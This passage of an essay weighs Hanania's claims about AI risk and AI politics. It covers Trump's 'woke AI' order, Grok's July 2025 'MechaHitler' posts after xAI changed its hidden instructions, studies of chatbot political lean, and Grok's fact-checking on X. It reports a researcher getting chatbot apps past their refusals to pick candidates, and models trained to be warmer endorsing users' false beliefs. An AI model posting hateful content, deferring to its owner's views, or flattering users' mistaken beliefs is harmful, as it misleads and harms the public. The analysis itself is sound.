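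0.65² × 0.70 × 0.75² × 0.90³ ≈ 0.12

He then allows a 40% chance that nothing can prevent the catastrophe and another 40% chance that politics will block any solution that exists:

0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.04

That leaves a chance of about 4% that AI threatens humanity's existence and that people can do something about it.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the arguments are independent, and Hanania concedes that they are not. He notes that the power-seeking argument may be just one way for alignment to be easy, and that his two doubts about intelligence are similar. Treating each pair as a single argument, with the higher of its two probabilities, raises the 12% to about 22% and the 4% to about 8%.

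Hanania expects finer distinctions to favor him, since he could list many ways of solving alignment and give each its own probability. But if alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, all the ways it could be easy have a combined probability of 30%. A reader made the related objection under the essay that somebody could use the same method to prove that doom is nearly certain, by listing the ways AI might kill everyone and assigning each a probability.

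The method also assumes that each argument would be enough to prevent disaster, which is doubtful for some of them. Hanania himself says that competing AIs could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. He also argues that alignment may be easy because developers could just tell an LLM to use common sense, but this helps only if they do it. Gemini's language model could probably have identified who served in the German army, but Google had given it a rule that bypassed this knowledge.

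Hanania considers 4% high enough that people should work on the problem, and he is glad that some do. But he worries that frightening politicians could lead them to delay a very beneficial technology indefinitely, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. He therefore supports work on AI safety in the catastrophic sense as long as it stays technical, and he applauds those who look for "narrow technical fixes instead of lobbying for government control over the industry."

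### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that was partly a response to Gemini. In it he complains that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The model is plainly Gemini, though he does not name it or mention the soldiers. He attributes the pictures to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, and leaves out Google's explanation that its rule had misfired. He also calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI," using "existential" for political slant, whereas safety researchers use it for human extinction.

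The order applies only to federal purchases and allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

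Gemini's rewriting of requests would have violated both principles, since it falsified history and users could not normally see the added words. But the order defines an LLM as a model that produces natural-language responses, so it does not automatically cover image generators. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget director, Russell Vought (2025), tells agencies buying image tools to use the guidance "where practicable."

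Vought's guidance for LLMs mainly requires paperwork. Every vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, summaries of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides and a way to report biased output. An agency can also ask for the hidden instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political questions. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance does not prohibit the purchase of any particular model.

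Hanania argues that vague civil rights rules lead companies to do more than the rules require, and this approach could have a similar effect. Terms like "ideological dogmas" are also vague, and a vendor that misjudges them could lose a contract. To be safe, it might tilt its model to the right or have it avoid political subjects altogether. The order reduces this risk by letting a vendor keep a political judgment in its model and still satisfy the neutrality principle, as long as it discloses that judgment.

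## Grok, AI fact-checking and Hanania's 2026 argument

Hanania's remark about Gemini comes from an UnHerd column of April 8, 2026, in which he predicts that AI will make public debate more rational. He starts with Justine Sacco, who tweeted a joke about AIDS and being white before a flight to Cape Town in 2013. By the time she landed, outraged Twitter users had got her fired. Many people date the start of cancel culture to that episode. Hanania blames social media for it, and for populism on both left and right. Platforms reward engagement, and most people enjoy hearing that their own side is morally superior, so the largest accounts tend to be sensational and careless with facts.

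Hanania credits the writer Dan Williams with the contrast between populist social media and technocratic AI. Williams published *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* on March 3, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams as calling LLMs "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts.

Hanania thinks LLMs favor sources that elites consider credible. He argues that companies have a reason to supply accurate answers because customers pay for them. He adds that two intelligent people who have the same information and honestly want the truth may still disagree about politics, but they will disagree less than two random people would, and neither will adopt Hitler's views or deny the 2020 election result.

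Hanania suspects that capable models converge in the same way. He doubts that anyone could build a model that codes well and discusses many subjects sensibly but prefers Libs of TikTok, a right-wing social media account, to the prestige press. He concludes that developers who force a political line on a model will make it worse, and cites Gemini and Grok as examples.

Hanania accepts that training can skew a model, and he thinks Grok still has a subtle right-wing tilt. So his argument depends on how far a company can skew a good model before its quality suffers.

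### What went wrong with Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and Musk presented it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Grok answers questions publicly on his social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

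Musk also intervened openly. In July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and he promised to fix the answer in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." xAI also told it that such claims should be well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 8, Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. It recommended Hitler as the man to deal with them and called itself MechaHitler.

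xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, but its later apology blamed something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the explanation. An update on the night of July 7 had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Two others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, keeping things engaging. Grok reads the earlier posts in a thread before it replies, so in a hateful thread these lines pushed it towards more hate. xAI deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new instructions.

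If xAI is right, the episode only partly supports Hanania, since two of the three lines had no political content. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz doubts that the "politically incorrect" line could have caused the posts by itself, because he is confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not produce such posts. He suspects xAI had also retrained the model. He thinks moving a model to the right is difficult, but that a careful developer could avoid this kind of disaster.

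Mowshowitz also quotes an AI developer who posts as Roon. Roon thinks a hidden instruction alone produces a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions," whereas training on thousands of well-chosen sample answers could work well. Rozado's inexpensive right-leaning model of 2023 supports the second claim.

### Whether Musk gave up

Hanania writes that Musk then "pulled the plug" on the experiment and that Grok has since behaved much more like other models. But Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that within days of the MechaHitler posts, the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok was checking Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok the same political questions, and Brookings reports that more than half of the answers had moved to the right.

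In late February 2026, about six weeks before Hanania's column, Musk was still advertising Grok's politics. He posted that "Grok 4.20 is BASED" (internet slang for defying liberal opinion) because, he said, it was the only AI that did not equivocate about whether America is on stolen land. Grok's answer was no, ChatGPT's and Claude's were yes, and Gemini's was that the question is complex. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) quotes an xAI spokesperson calling Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence."

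Hanania could fairly reply that Grok was advertised as further right than its answers were. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) describes conservatives' complaints in November 2025 that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket when shown a Virginia ballot. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a Washington Post test in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, and Grok also leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

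The results in October 2026 were very different. Convovo, a research studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 midterm races. It asked three times per race and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time and GPT the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The two models agreed in less than 10% of races. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of the 72 heavily Democratic districts.

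Those percentages count only the answers that named a major-party candidate. 林 (2026) gives the full counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, based on 1,437 answers from each model. GPT named a Democrat in 1,082 of its answers (75%) and refused in 313, while Grok named a Republican in 952 (66%) and refused in 375.

A forced choice also shows which way a model leans but not how strongly. A model that found the Republican slightly preferable in every race would pick the Republican every time. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse the question. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the apps to answer, and that their picks largely matched the earlier ones.

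Much of Grok's lean may have come from its web searches, which turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, and that some of its requests contained hidden extra instructions. So a capable model can rely on much the kind of source that Hanania thought it would reject, whether or not it would favor those sources without a search tool.

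Changing a chatbot's sources does not always change its politics, however. When Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, in 2025, it cited a handful of conservative outlets in every answer, but its answers were still left of center. Truth Search runs on Perplexity, an AI search service. The conservative articles it cited often had little to do with the question.

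### Fact-checks on X

Hanania's main evidence concerns questions of fact rather than choices between candidates. It comes from a preprint, *@Grok Is This True?*, about X users who ask an AI whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

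Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate Republican posts as inaccurate. Hanania finds it remarkable that Grok still rates Democrats as more truthful, even though Musk designed it to be anti-woke and mostly Republicans consult it.

Renault and his co-authors also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's public replies agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The rates for versions of Grok available to developers did not differ from the human rate by a statistically significant amount.

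In the revised preprint, *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite a total of 1,555,275 requests and add a comparison on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By that measure Grok-3 was nearly as reliable as a professional, though the professionals often disagreed with one another.

Hanania's inference from the party gap is partly circular. Grok's verdicts can show that Republicans post more falsehoods only if the verdicts are accurate, and he offers the same verdicts as a sign that Grok remained reliable under Musk. If both bots had learned a left slant from similar training text, they would produce the same gap. Users also chose which posts to check. If they mostly checked outlandish posts from Republicans but a wider mix from Democrats, Republican posts would fail more often even if the parties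 were equally truthful overall.

Hanania does cite evidence that doesn't depend on Grok. Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections and rate one another's, flags Republican posts more often. He says other research finds that Republicans share more false information and are worse at telling true claims from false ones. Renault and his co-authors also say that their result agrees with earlier work that used professionals and crowds instead of Grok. Hanania is therefore probably right about the difference between the parties. But this evidence supports Grok's accuracy only in general, because a model could get the overall pattern right and still misjudge many individual posts.

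Community Notes is also a limited check. X never displays a note confirming that a post is true, so counting visible notes measures how many corrections a party's posts attract but not how many of its posts are accurate. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026, and 3.3% carried a visible note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. It named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers, and most of the rest mentioned unnamed reports or searches, so readers often could not tell whether Grok was relying on the credible sources Hanania expects.

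Grok may even be weakening the independent check. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* (2026) describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from earlier trends.

### Accuracy on facts and lean on values

Musk's politics do not seem to have hurt Grok's accuracy much on plain facts. In February 2026, researchers gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC news. Grok 4 got 95.0% right, just behind the leader at 95.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise, as questions from people who believe a rumor often do.

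Chatbots made more errors on harder tests. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots, including Grok, about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers on elections contained a factual mistake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The British charity Full Fact found that Grok and other chatbots made mistakes about breaking news, and that some models misidentified AI-generated pictures as real.

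This kind of accuracy does not determine a model's politics. Two people who agree on every fact about the death penalty, including the disputed question of whether it deters murder, can still disagree about whether the state should execute murderers, because that depends on values. Hanania's argument about intelligent minds applies mainly to factual questions. Musk's example of stolen land involves both facts and values, because historians can establish who took which land, but calling it stolen is also a moral judgment. A company can train a model to give the answers it prefers on questions that involve values without damaging the model's ability to code or report the news.

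Most measurements of slant concern these value questions. In a 2025 Stanford study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans rate chatbots' answers to political questions, and users from both parties saw a left slant in them, including in Grok's. Later that year, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. The mainstream ones still leaned left when they answered, though Gemini consistently refused. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, but the Pew Research Center's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal."

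The same tests include the best evidence for Hanania's claim that political training makes a model worse. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing network Gab, scored at the far right of Pew's scale. But it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently when asked again, and it wrote "agreeStrongly" instead of "strongly agree." Gab may just be worse at training models than larger companies are, since Grok moved right without these problems.

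OpenAI, which has its own evaluation, told Miller that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show detectable political bias. If that figure includes responses to every recipe and coding question, ChatGPT could still lean strongly in its answers to the few political ones. Brookings also complains that OpenAI has not released enough detail for anyone to repeat its 500-prompt test.

### Whether buyers want accuracy

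Hanania expects slanted models to do worse in the market. He cites the "Freedom Phone," which conservative influencers promoted in 2021 for $500 and which turned out to be a Chinese phone that normally sold for $119. He concludes that people buy what is useful, whatever its politics, and that nobody chooses to be brainwashed.

However, partisans who are sure their side is right will see a model that agrees with them as the accurate one. xAI markets Grok as a tool for finding "maximum truth." Brookings notes that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, and the split between Grok's and Perplexity's users on X suggests some people already choose a model by party.

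The evidence on persuasion is mixed. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. When people knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. USAPP's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) is more encouraging for Hanania. It describes an experiment that used real statements by Trump, most of them false.

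Hanania thinks conspiracy theorists will trust AI because it listens patiently and never condescends, and he cites a 2024 paper in which conversations with LLMs weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for months. But when Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, of the University of Oxford, trained several models to be warmer, the models made more mistakes and more often endorsed users' false beliefs. If customers prefer warmer models, competition could make chatbots less accurate, especially for the people Hanania most wants them to correct.

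### The retreat from disparate impact as a test

President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact allows a rough test of Hanania's older theory. If fear of the doctrine had been keeping chatbots on the left, they should have moved right once the threat eased. Brookings compared its results with Rozado's from 2024 and found that chatbots other than Grok had not moved meaningfully to the right.

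This is weak evidence against him. Brookings ran its quizzes only months after the order, and Hanania thinks the law changes norms over decades. Trump's order left Title VII in place, so workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The models had also learned from text that people wrote before 2025. The quizzes cover subjects such as globalization and abortion, which have little to do with hiring law. If the chatbots had moved right, the July order against "woke AI" would have explained the shift equally well.

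Comparing companies avoids some of these problems. OpenAI and xAI work under the same federal law, but by October 2026 their models were recommending opposite parties. The law cannot explain that difference, though it could still help explain why most large developers lean the same way. Musk had also started selling Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots in 2023, while the government was still enforcing disparate impact.
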